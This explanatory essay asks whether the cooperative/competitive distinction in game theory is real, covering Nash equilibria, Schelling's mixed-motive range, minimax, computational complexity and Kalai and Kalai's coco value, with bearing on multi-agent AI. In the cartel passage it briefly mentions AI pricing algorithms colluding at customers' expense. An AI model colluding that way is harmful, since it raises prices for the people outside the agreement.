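# Cooperative and competitive games: whether the distinction is real or a matter of perspective, and what follows for multi-agent AI

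## What "cooperative" and "competitive" mean

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each party's result depends partly on what the others do. Economists, biologists, political scientists and AI researchers commonly sort games into cooperative, competitive and mixed ones. Chess is the standard example of a competitive game, while two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are in a cooperative one. Some writers object that this sorting describes the observer more than the game, because the same contest can be seen as a collaboration from another angle or at another level. Whether the difference lies in the games or in how someone looks at them matters to anyone who trains or deploys many AI agents together, because they use the same distinction to decide what to reward those agents for and how to judge their conduct.

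The same relationship can be described as both cooperative and competitive. *Multiagent Framework*, a section of a current AI textbook, describes two stores next door to each other. Both owners may want a clean, inviting street, but they also want the same customers, and they may not care at all about the details of each other's shops. A tourist office that compares this street with one across town will see partners, while a shopper who compares the prices in the two windows will see rivals. Both have the facts right, but the choice of label need not be arbitrary, because they may be using the same pair of words to answer different questions.

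### Players, payoffs and the giving game

In game theory, a game consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, and it need not be money. A strategy can be a single move or a random choice among moves with set probabilities, as when a poker player bluffs one time in ten.

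The central idea for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defined it, under the name "equilibrium point", as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, provided players may choose their moves at random. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. Economists compare how good outcomes are using the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

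The giving game is a small example of how much the two can differ. Two players choose at the same time whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. If both give, each pays 1 and receives 3, for a payoff of 2. If only one gives, the giver ends with −1 and the other with 3. In each cell below, Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
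| **Player 1 withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Player 2 gives, Player 1 gets 2 by giving and 3 by withholding. If Player 2 withholds, Player 1 gets −1 by giving and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases, because a player who gives loses 1, and the same is true for Player 2. In Nash's term, withholding dominates giving, and no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy. So both players withhold and get 0. Mutual giving would be a Pareto improvement worth 2 to each of them, but neither can bring it about alone, and if both were giving, each would gain by switching to withholding.

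This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a widely studied game. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harold Kuhn recalls that the mathematician Albert Tucker had a room in Stanford's psychology department while on leave there in 1950, and a psychologist invited him to give a seminar. Tucker made up the dilemma for the seminar to show that an equilibrium can be socially undesirable. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a version with the payoffs (3,3), (0,4), (4,0) and (1,1). It is the same game as the giving game, because it only adds 1 to every payoff, which changes nobody's preferences.

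### Four uses of the words

Whether the giving game is cooperative or competitive depends on which of four uses of the words someone has in mind.

In one use, "cooperative" is a term from cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics that assumes players can make binding agreements and studies which coalitions form and how they share the gains. Nash's cooperative game has players, strategies and "payoffs as usual", but the players may also communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. In the seminar with Kuhn, John Harsanyi said that players in a cooperative game can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, while players in a non-cooperative game can do neither. The giving game as described above has no umpire, so it is non-cooperative. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who want AI systems to cooperate, warn that the terminology is confusing, because "cooperative AI" relies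 mostly on non-cooperative game theory.

In this first use, "cooperative" has little to do with harmony, as a cartel shows. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each can keep its price high or cut it. A high price costs a firm 1 in lost sales and is worth 3 to its rival, so the firms are playing the giving game, and both cut. Now suppose a contract lets an outside body fine any firm that cuts, and the fine is 2. Cutting against a rival with a high price then yields 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from keeping the price high. Cutting against a rival that also cuts yields −2, which is less than −1. The contract makes the game cooperative, and both firms keep their prices high. Their goals have not changed, and each would still cut if it could avoid the fine. Harsanyi's definition would equally cover a firm that used an irrevocable threat to extort a larger share of the profit. The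 customers, whose payoffs are not in the table, pay more. Cooperation at the expense of others who would have benefited from competition is called collusion, and Conitzer and Oesterheld mention AI pricing algorithms as a case where people should want less cooperation.

The firms can also reach the same high price without a contract. Suppose they meet in the market period after period, and each keeps its price high until the other cuts, then cuts forever. This strategy, which Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss, is called grim trigger. If a firm values next period's payoff at a fraction γ of the same payoff today, then a high price forever is worth 2/(1 − γ), while a cut brings in 3 once and 0 ever after. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good as cutting when γ is at least 1/3. Because no one outside enforces the arrangement, this second cartel falls under non-cooperative game theory,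 while the cartel with a contract falls under cooperative game theory, even though customers pay the same prices in both.

Nash thought the line between cooperative and non-cooperative games could be moved. He proposed to analyse cooperative games by writing the negotiations into the rules, so that each offer or threat becomes a move in a larger non-cooperative game. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* argues, by contrast, that many supposedly non-cooperative setups rest on unstated cooperative assumptions. This disagreement is about which kind of model is more basic, and resolving it would not settle how far any two players' interests agree.

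The second use of "cooperative" refers to agreement of interests. *Multiagent Framework* calls agents fully cooperative when they share the same utility function, so that every outcome gives all of them the same payoff. The giving game is not cooperative in this sense, because the outcome Player 1 likes best, (3,−1), is the one Player 2 likes least. This use is easily confused with the one about contracts. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built from large language models, says that a system whose agents have aligned payoffs "essentially operates as a cooperative game". In Nash's vocabulary, such a system is a cooperative game only if it also has an umpire to enforce contracts.

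Shared interests don't guarantee success either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes a game in which two people each name a positive integer, without talking, and both win a prize if the numbers match. The payoffs don't favor any one number, so the players can fail even though their interests don't conflict. They usually match, because most people pick 1, which stands out as the smallest.

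In the third use, "cooperative" describes a move. Theorists label one move in the Prisoner's Dilemma "cooperate" and the other "defect", and in the giving game, cooperating means giving. A player can make a cooperative move even in a game where interests clash, so the three uses can appear together without contradiction, although the result usually looks contradictory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Prisoner's Dilemma among "competitive settings", in contrast to games of pure coordination. A language model that gives in the giving game has thus made a cooperative move in a competitive setting, within a non-cooperative game.

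Finally, people cooperate simply by playing together. Poker players turn up on the agreed evening, take turns, and settle their debts. They also jointly uphold the game's rules, one of which is that they must not team up at the table. Nash chose poker as the most obvious target for his theory because the "accepted ethics of fair play imply non-cooperative playing". It is consistent to call poker cooperative because the players keep the game going together and competitive because they must not team up.

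### Schelling's range

Of the four uses, the one about interests matters most in the dispute over perspective, and the economist Thomas Schelling gave it its standard form. Schelling (1980) complained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that game theorists had divided games into zero-sum and everything else. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one of two players can gain only what the other loses. Schelling put these games at one end of a range and, at the other, games in which the players rank all outcomes identically and win or lose together. He called everything in between mixed-motive. The name refers to the relation between the players, which is partly a partnership and partly a contest, and not to any confusion about what they want.

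His illustration uses Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. In the pure conflict version, Moriarty wins a prize if they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it if they do not. In the pure coordination version, both win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. In a third version, both win if they meet, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another. The three versions have the same trains, stations and available moves, and differ only in what each man gets from the result, so someone watching the two men could not tell which game they were playing.

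Schelling also plotted each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In pure conflict all the points lie on a line that slopes down, and in pure common interest they lie on a line that slopes up. In a mixed game, at least one pair of points is joined by a line that slopes up and at least one pair by a line that slopes down. The giving game is mixed. The line from (0,0) to (2,2) rises because both players prefer mutual giving to mutual withholding, and the line from (−1,3) to (3,−1) falls because each player would rather receive without giving than give without receiving.

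Schelling noticed that English has the word "partners" for players at one end of the spectrum and "opponents" for players at the other, but no good word for those in the middle. In a footnote, he added that games that are not zero-sum belong as properly under a theory of partnership as under a theory of conflict, and that the vocabulary of partnership has some merit for a problem like limiting a war. This is a concession to the view that the labels depend on perspective, but it covers only games that are not zero-sum.

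He also gave an example of a game that combines pure conflict with pure coordination. O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz had two teams of three play a zero-sum game. They separated all six players and put their telephones on a single line, so the opposing team could hear everything teammates said to each other. They allowed no codes agreed in advance. Each player was in pure conflict with three opponents while in pure coordination with two teammates.

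According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Schelling held that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) supports this with a count. If two players have two strategies each, and only their rankings of the four outcomes matter, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count doesn't show how often each game occurs in life, and the paper states only as a belief that pure conflict is rare in the real world. Its figures on research are firmer. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, roughly 10 to 15 percent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research. The paper suggests one reason is that two-player zero-sum games are easier to solve.

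A game's place on the range does not by itself determine how it will go. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for being the lower one, which they split if they tie. At 7 and 7 each gets 9. An agent can get 10 by dropping to 6, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each gets 2. This happens even though the two payoffs never differ by more than 4, and it still happens when more levels of quality are added to bring the agents' interests arbitrarily close to agreement.

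### The sorting in current AI research

AI research has turned Schelling's range into three categories. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an introductory course, sorts interactions into fully cooperative, fully competitive and mixed-motive, and adds that virtually all human interactions are mixed, including those within a family or a sports team. Hao and colleagues use the same categories for systems of language models. Benchmark builders have recently moved toward mixed-motive interactions. *M3-BENCH* (2026) tests language-model agents on 24 mixed-motive games, and *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is a training platform for relationships that involve both cooperation and competition in every period.

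*PIVOTSBench* (2026), which tests how well models read human relationships, instead uses a five-point scale from highly cooperative (+2) to highly competitive (−2). It rates a championship doubles pair in tennis +2 and salespeople on the same team −1. The scale uses one number for both the alignment of people's goals and their willingness to share, but the two can differ. Salespeople whose commissions conflict may still trade tips, and scientists who want the same cure may hide their data from each other. The doubles pair's rating also depends on leaving out their opponents, with whom they are competing.

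Some hobbyists who design tabletop games divide them into two genres, those in which one player wins and the rest lose, and those in which everyone wins or loses together. They propose a third, "cohabitive" games, in which one player's success is not tied to another's success or failure. A runner who wants to beat a personal record has this kind of goal, and so does an ordinary investor, who would not pay ten dollars to make a billionaire poorer. One of these designers ran a play-money stock market and saw players make reckless trades near the end of the evening. The trades would probably lose money on average, but only first place counted, so players who were behind had no reason to care how far behind they finished.

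This genre is familiar to game theorists. Most textbook games, like the giving game, assume players who want as much as they can get and don't care what others get. Their goals are separate, but each player's payoff depends on the other's move, so most cohabitive games would fall in Schelling's middle. The proposal does highlight that much of the rivalry in parlour games comes from the rule for declaring a winner. If players in the play-money market were scored on their own totals, they would have no reason to make the reckless trades.

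### Five senses of "perspective"

The claim that a game is cooperative or competitive depending on perspective may mean any of five things, and each needs its own test.

- The units of payoff may change. Adding 1 to every number in the giving game left it the same game, but it remains to be seen whether some other change of scale could make a conflict appear or vanish.
- The number of players counted may change. The cartel's table has two players in it, and a table that included the customers would have more.
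- What the players care about may change. A player who wants to finish ahead of the other, or who wants the largest total for both, will not read the payoffs of the giving game as its inventor did.
- The frame may change, meaning the choice of which options and outcomes count as part of the game. In the cartel, a fine made mutual giving stable, and so did repetition without end between firms that cared enough about later periods. Schelling pointed out that even pure conflict stops being pure once a player can threaten damage or offer compensation.
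- The level may change, meaning the unit whose gains and losses someone adds up: an individual, a group, or everyone affected. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* draws a distinction of this sort between the individual's perspective, which serves one party's goals, and the planner's, which looks to the welfare of a whole population.

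## What sets pure conflict and pure common interest apart

In two-player games at the ends of Schelling's range, the distinction between cooperative and competitive is real, because a player who mistakes one kind of game for the other will usually do worse. In pure conflict, each player can work out a safe way to play without knowing the other's plans, and gains nothing by talking. In pure common interest, there may be no way of playing that is safe with every partner, but one honest sentence can solve the problem.

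### The minimax theorem

Holmes and Moriarty are again on separate trains, in the version where Moriarty wants to get off where Holmes does. Suppose catching Holmes at the next station is worth 3 to Moriarty, because the place is deserted. Catching him at the end of the line is worth 1, and missing him is worth 0. Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

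| Moriarty's payoff | Holmes gets off | Holmes stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty gets off** | 3 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stays on** | 0 | 1 |

If Holmes can predict Moriarty's choice, he avoids him, so no fixed choice guarantees Moriarty more than 0. If Moriarty can predict Holmes's choice, he catches him, and Holmes does best to stay on and lose 1. The better guesser therefore gains the difference between 0 and 1. Choosing at random removes this advantage. If Moriarty gets off one time in four, he averages 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 when Holmes gets off and 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 when Holmes stays on. If Holmes also gets off one time in four, Moriarty averages 3/4 whatever he does. So Moriarty can guarantee himself 3/4, and Holmes can stop him from getting more.

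John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures meet in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state his minimax theorem as

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V

Here A is the table of Player 1's payoffs, x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, and xᵀAy is Player 1's average payoff under those strategies. The left side is the highest average payoff Player 1 can guarantee, and the middle is the lowest average payoff Player 2 can hold Player 1 to. V is the value of the game.

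Every equilibrium therefore gives Player 1 exactly V, since Player 1 can guarantee at least V and Player 2 can prevent Player 1 from getting more. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If a game has two equilibria, pairing Player 1's strategy from one with Player 2's strategy from the other gives another equilibrium, because each strategy guarantees its player's result whatever the opponent does. That guarantee is only a minimum, and a different strategy may do better against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every time.

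Honest talk is useless too. If Moriarty telephoned Holmes and truthfully announced his next move, he would lose exactly what Holmes gained by using the information. Moriarty therefore has no reason to tell the truth, and Holmes has no reason to listen. Moriarty can get 3/4 without calling, and Holmes can hold him to that by ignoring any call.

Robert Aumann, quoted in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, called two-person zero-sum games "one of the few areas in game theory, and indeed in the social sciences" that yield a fairly sharp and unique prediction. That prediction depends on the games having two players as well as being zero-sum. Cai and colleagues studied a class of zero-sum games with more players, in which everyone plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, and found that different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs.

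### Choosing the same solution

Almost none of this holds in the game where two people win a prize by naming the same integer. Every matching pair is an equilibrium and gives both players the best possible outcome. But the strategies are not interchangeable. If one player names 1 because (1, 1) is an equilibrium and the other names 7 because (7, 7) is one, neither wins. No choice guarantees a win either, since the result depends on what the partner names.

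When players have purely common interests, talk works immediately. If two players need to name the same number, and one says "seven" and the other believes it, both want to name 7. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes such an announcement as self-committing, because once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out. Talk is less reliable between the two extremes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either can announce that they will drive straight on, and either can pretend not to have heard, so they may still crash however long they talk.

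Treating a partner as an opponent can leave both players worse off. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) describes two diners who prefer different food, one Chinese and the other Italian, but care most about eating together. Suppose a shared meal is worth 2 to the diner who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and eating alone is worth 0. A diner who treats this as pure conflict will look for the highest average payoff they can guarantee. The diner who prefers Chinese food does this by going to the Chinese restaurant only one time in three, which yields 2/3 on average whatever the other does. If the other diner is equally cautious, each usually goes to the restaurant they like less, and they meet only four times in nine. Both average 2/3, whereas agreeing on either restaurant would give each of them at least 1.

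The diners' game shows that advice that is right for Holmes can be wrong for someone else, and that whether it is right depends on the payoffs, not the observer's attitude. Because the game mixes conflict and common interest, it does not show that every game is purely one or the other.

### How hard each kind of game is to solve

The two ends also differ from the middle in how much computation they take to solve. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. Common-interest games are even easier if the whole payoff table is given, because the players need only find its largest number.

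No one knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games, although Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The problem belongs to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, which can be found by following a path that may be extremely long. It is also PPAD-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) shows how opposed payoffs affect difficulty in games where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. The classical version, in which one side wins what the other loses, is tractable, but versions in which the two sides' payoffs need not oppose each other can be PPAD-complete even with only two battlefields.

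Games of pure common interest become hard to solve when the players know different things, so the two pure cases are not always easy. Chu and Halpern proved this in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver must make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its three terms. Player 1 sees only the variable in that term and declares it true or false, while Player 2 sees only the clause and names one of its terms. Both get 3 if Player 2 names the term that chance picked and Player 1's declaration makes it true, and both get 0 otherwise.

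Player 2 names the right term one time in three, so the pair can average at most 1. They reach 1 only if Player 1's declarations satisfy every clause, so anyone who can find the best joint plan can also solve the puzzle. Finding that plan is therefore NP-complete, as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The players could find the best plan by searching a full payoff table, but the table can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

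Games of pure conflict become hard to solve when each side consists of several people who choose independently, as bridge partners do. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) completed the classification of such games. Games between two individual players are tractable. Games between a team and a single opponent fall into an intermediate class, which lies inside PPAD and probably outside polynomial time. Games of two against two are PPAD-complete, as hard as games in general, even though teammates have identical payoffs and the two teams' payoffs are exact opposites. So the ease of solving chess-like games depends both on the players' opposed interests and on each side having a single decision-maker.

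Other results from 2026 removed one argument for this picture but left most of it intact. OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, as Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. The hypothesis said roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein had relied on it in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* to argue that finding an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff must be slow. Their theorem no longer rules out a faster method.

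The difficulty of finding any equilibrium at all rests on different assumptions. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) showed that finding even a sufficiently close approximation takes more than polynomial time if a hypothesis about PPAD is true. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the new 3-SAT algorithms do not directly contradict that hypothesis, because it already allows for savings of the size they achieve. A proof that P equals NP would make all these problems tractable, but Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* listed whether P equals NP as still an open question in December 2026.

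Deng and colleagues also widened the gap. They scale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and call a set of strategies an ε-approximate equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε by switching. For two players, the best polynomial-time method they report reaches an ε of about 0.31. If the PPAD hypothesis holds, for every ε below 1 there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time method can reach that ε. Every set of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium, so under this hypothesis, polynomial-time methods that work for any number of players can guarantee almost nothing. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium.

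Rubinstein and Yakov Babichenko proved that no rule for adapting to past rounds leads quickly to even an approximate equilibrium in every game, Quanta Magazine reported. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (2026) conjectures that an efficient learning rule that reliably reached equilibrium would make every problem in PPAD tractable. The paper supports the conjecture for three families of learning rules but leaves the general case open.

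### A change of units

The first of the five senses of "perspective" was a change in the units of payoff, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change that player's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Each player's scale can change separately, because the game doesn't fix how many of Player 1's units equal one of Player 2's.

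This makes the phrase "zero-sum" misleading, as the blog post *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each say heads or tails. Alice gets 1 if they match, Bob gets 1 if they don't, and the total is always 1. Subtracting 1 from all of Alice's payoffs makes the total zero, but it also makes the game look unfair, since Alice now gets 0 or -1 while Bob still gets 0 or 1. Multiplying Alice's original payoffs by 100 instead makes the total 100 when they match and 1 when they don't. Neither change affects what either player wants or should do. Whether a game's payoffs add up to a constant therefore depends on how someone writes them down.

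Whether the players' interests are opposed does not depend on the units used to measure their payoffs. On Schelling's graph, new units can stretch or shift either axis, but they can't change whether a line rises or falls. In the giving game, both players prefer mutual giving to mutual withholding. If Player 1's payoffs are multiplied by any positive number a, and Player 2's by any positive number c, then Player 1 gains 2a and Player 2 gains 2c when they move from mutual withholding to mutual giving. Both gains are positive, so no choice of units will turn the giving game into pure conflict.

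Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, call a two-player game strictly competitive if, whenever the players change their mixed strategies, either one gains and the other loses or neither payoff changes. They proved that every such game of pure conflict is zero-sum, except that the players' payoffs may be in different units. Aumann had asserted this result without proof, and some textbooks had repeated it.

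One of their two proofs uses little more than averages. It first rescales Player 1's gains and Player 2's losses to run from 0 to 1. The two tables must then have their 1s in the same cells and their 0s in the same cells, since otherwise some move between cells would break the rule. If the tables differed anywhere, the players could mix between a cell with a 1 and a cell with a 0 so that Player 1's average gain equaled the gain in the cell where the tables differ most. By strict competition, Player 2's average loss would then equal the loss in that cell, so the average difference between the tables across the mix would equal the largest difference. But the mix gives some weight to a cell where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller. This contradiction shows that the tables are identical.

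*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the result to a much wider class of games, including some with infinitely many moves. This provides a clear test of the claim that competition is a matter of perspective. An observer can choose the scale on which payoffs are measured, and therefore their total, but whether any scale makes that total constant depends on the game itself.

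### Why opposed rankings are not enough

The proof depends on letting players take gambles. Without them, a game can look like pure conflict when it isn't. Suppose a game has three outcomes, with payoffs (3,0), (2,2) and (0,3). Player 1 ranks them in that order and Player 2 ranks them in reverse, so any move from one to another helps one player and hurts the other. But a fair coin toss between (3,0) and (0,3) is worth 1.5 to each player, so both would rather have the middle outcome, which is worth 2.

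Two heirs disputing an estate might have exactly these payoffs. Each wants all of it but values the first half twice as much as the second, so half is worth two-thirds as much as the whole. If each has an even chance of winning everything in court, both do better by splitting the estate equally, even if going to court is free. The total amount of property is the same however they divide it, so the dispute is zero-sum in property but not in payoffs. On Schelling's graph, the even split lies above the line joining the other two outcomes, and the space between that point and the line represents room for agreement. Khan and colleagues accordingly warn that a game in which the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders may not remain one of pure conflict once they can mix their strategies.

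### How rare pure conflict is, and how easily it ends

Only 6 of the 144 two-player, two-strategy games counted in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* are candidates for pure conflict, in which the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the names of the rows or columns does not change a game, so each game accounts for four pairs, and there are 576/4 = 144 games. Each of Player 1's rankings has exactly one reverse, so 24 pairs, or 6 games, have opposite rankings. Another 6 games have identical rankings, and the remaining 132 are mixed.

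Even the 6 are only candidates, since their payoffs must also lie on a straight line. Hughes and colleagues simulated 1,000 two-player, two-action games with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1, and measured how far each game's four totals were from being equal. Very few games came close. By calculation, fewer than two in a thousand should have all four totals within 0.1 of one another. Their test is flawed because it depends on the units, so it would reject the version of matching pennies with Alice's payoffs multiplied by 100. Allowing for changes of scale would count more games as close to pure conflict, but exact pure conflict would still have probability zero, because the payoffs would have to fall precisely on a line.

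Payoffs in real life are not random, and people design chess, poker and tennis to be contests. But the count and the simulation show that pure conflict requires an exact fit between two sets of payoffs, which small additions can spoil. A third player can spoil it by giving two players a reason to team up. With only two players, two additions are enough to spoil it.

One thing that can end pure conflict is a way of helping the other player. Suppose that after their trains stop, Holmes and Moriarty can each give up 1 so that the other gains 3, as in the giving game. If Moriarty has caught Holmes at the deserted station, the payoffs are 3 for Moriarty and −3 for Holmes when neither gives, and 5 and −1 when both do. Both men prefer that both give, so the game is no longer pure conflict. Withholding still dominates giving, so their behaviour need not change, but both would now gain from an enforceable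 contract to give. In the original game, no contract could have made both better off. The conflict would have stayed pure only if each unit given up had added exactly one unit to the other's payoff, on the scale where the payoffs sum to zero.

The other is a way for both to lose. Suppose Moriarty can derail both trains, in which case each man would lose 10. Holmes and Moriarty now agree that every other outcome is better than this one, so a telephone call becomes worth making. Moriarty can tell Holmes to get off at the deserted station or face a derailment. If Holmes believes him, he will get off and lose 3 instead of 10. It is less clear whether Holmes should believe him, because Moriarty would also lose 10 by carrying out the threat.

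## Splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part

Once Moriarty can derail both trains, he and Holmes are in a mixed game, which is part partnership and part contest. For two players, simple arithmetic seems enough to work out how much of the game is each.

Let A be the table of Player 1's payoffs and B the table of Player 2's. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write the game as a sum of two simpler ones:

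(A, B) = ((A+B)/2, (A+B)/2) + ((A−B)/2, (B−A)/2)

The part to the left of the plus sign gives both players the average of their two payoffs, so it is a common-interest game. The part to the right gives each player half of their lead over the other, so it is zero-sum. Adding the two parts restores the original payoffs in every cell, and no other pair of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game does this. Because the zero-sum part adds nothing to the players' total, the shared part must give each player half of that total, and the opposed part must be the remainder.

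If only Player 1 gives in the giving game, the payoffs are (−1, 3), which is the sum of a shared part, (1, 1), and an opposed part, (−2, 2). The gift therefore has the same effect as both players gaining 1 and the giver then handing over 2. Giving leaves the giver worse off by 1 because the loss of 2 in the opposed part exceeds the gain of 1 in the shared part.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai used the split to recommend how two players should divide their gains if they can sign binding contracts and pay each other. Each part is easy to solve alone. In the shared part the players pick the best outcome, and in the opposed part they play their minimax strategies. The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, adds the two results:

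coco value = largest entry of (A+B)/2 ± minimax value of (A−B)/2

Player 1 gets the version with the plus sign and Player 2 the version with the minus sign. In the following game, Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and Player 2 chooses Left or Right.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part, to each player | Opposed part, to Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Top, Right | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
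| Bottom, Left | 5, −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom, Right | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma. Bottom dominates Top and Right dominates Left, so without a contract the players end up with (2, 0). In the shared part, each player gets 4 at Top, Left. In the opposed part, Player 1 does better with Bottom whatever Player 2 does, and Player 2 can limit Player 1 to 1 by choosing Right. The coco value is therefore (4 + 1, 4 − 1) = (5, 3). To reach it, the players choose Top and Left, and Player 2 pays 1 to Player 1. Player 2 has to pay because Player 1 would do better than Player 2 if the talks failed. The contract raises the total payoff from 2 to 8, and each player gets half of the gain.

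In the opposed part, a threat such as Moriarty's counts only by how much more it would hurt Holmes than Moriarty. Each man loses 10 in a derailment, so it counts as 0. Moriarty could already average 3/4 in the opposed part by choosing his station at random, so the threat gains him nothing. If Moriarty would lose only 4 in a derailment and Holmes 10, Moriarty would come out ahead by 6. The opposed part counts half that difference, so he could guarantee himself 3 there. Under the coco value, Holmes would then lose 3 instead of 3/4. This calculation assumes that Moriarty can commit to carrying out the threat, which Holmes had reason to doubt.

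In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, and if both go there they make $300 and $100. If the $1 vendor went to the airport instead, that vendor would make $80 and the $3 vendor would make $600. The coco value is $440 for the $3 vendor and $240 for the $1 vendor, so the $3 vendor should pay the other $160 to go to the airport. John Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten each proposed a way of settling such disputes, and Kalai and Kalai point out that all the proposals agree once the players can pay each other.

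They also show that the coco value is the only division that meets five conditions. The players must get the largest total available. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's share. Giving a player a new option must never reduce that player's share, and adding an option equivalent to a mixture of existing ones must not change either player's share. A player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell must not end up with less. These conditions describe how a fair arbitrator would divide the total and don't predict what people will do.

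Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, extend the value to players who know different things. In their version, one vendor earns $1 per hot dog and the other $2. The airport always brings 40 sales, while the beach brings 200 on a sunny day and none on a cloudy one, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. If neither vendor knows the weather, the beach is worth 100 sales on average, and the coco value gives the $1 vendor $95 and the $2 vendor $145. If only the $1 vendor knows the weather, the values are $115 and $145. The vendors pool the forecast in the shared part, which raises the total by $20. In the opposed part, the informed vendor uses the forecast against the other and gains just enough to end up with the whole $20.

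### Why the units matter

Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's coco value, but multiplying the payoffs doesn't simply multiply the value. If Player 1's payoffs in the table above are doubled, the best entry in the shared part becomes (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and the opposed part is worth 2 to Player 1. The coco value is now (8, 4), which is (4, 4) in the old units, so Player 2 no longer has to pay anything. Multiplying Player 1's original payoffs by 6 would even change which outcome the players should choose, because Bottom, Left would have the largest total, 29 compared with 28 for Top, Left.

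The amount of opposition this split finds depends on the units used to measure each player's payoffs, although changing the units does not affect whether the players' interests are completely opposed. The coco value therefore needs payoffs that can be compared between players. Kalai and Kalai make them comparable by assuming that payoffs are money, that players can transfer money to each other one for one, and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the player who receives it.

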